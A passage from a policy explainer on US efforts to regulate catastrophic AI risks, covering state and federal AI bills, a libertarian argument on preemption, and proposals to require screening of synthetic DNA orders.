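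On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for addressing catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) replied that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' separate rules, which he considers costly and confusing. This objection is weaker for these three state laws than for most, because their definitions and main duties are nearly the same. It also concerns rules about how companies build AI, which a federal law could make uniform without affecting negligence claims.

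Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Until one becomes law, the state laws and the ordinary rules of negligence remain in force.

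### A rule for companies that make DNA

A government can also regulate the materials an attacker would need. Some companies make DNA to order, mostly for scientists. To screen an order, a company checks whether the DNA matches that of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

A law requiring screening would have advantages over one aimed at AI developers. It would apply whether the attacker had used a closed model, a foreign open-weight model or no AI at all, and nobody would have to prove that a chatbot had made the difference. Regulators would also have an easier job, because they would not have to judge what an unfamiliar model can do. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey said compulsory screening was one of the precautions that could greatly reduce the risk of an epidemic. However, their estimate also assumed strong protections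 on AI models, so it does not show the effect of screening alone.

The United States has so far relied mainly on conditions attached to federal research money. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy DNA from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

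In early 2026, Klobuchar and Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in Congress that would go further, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research.
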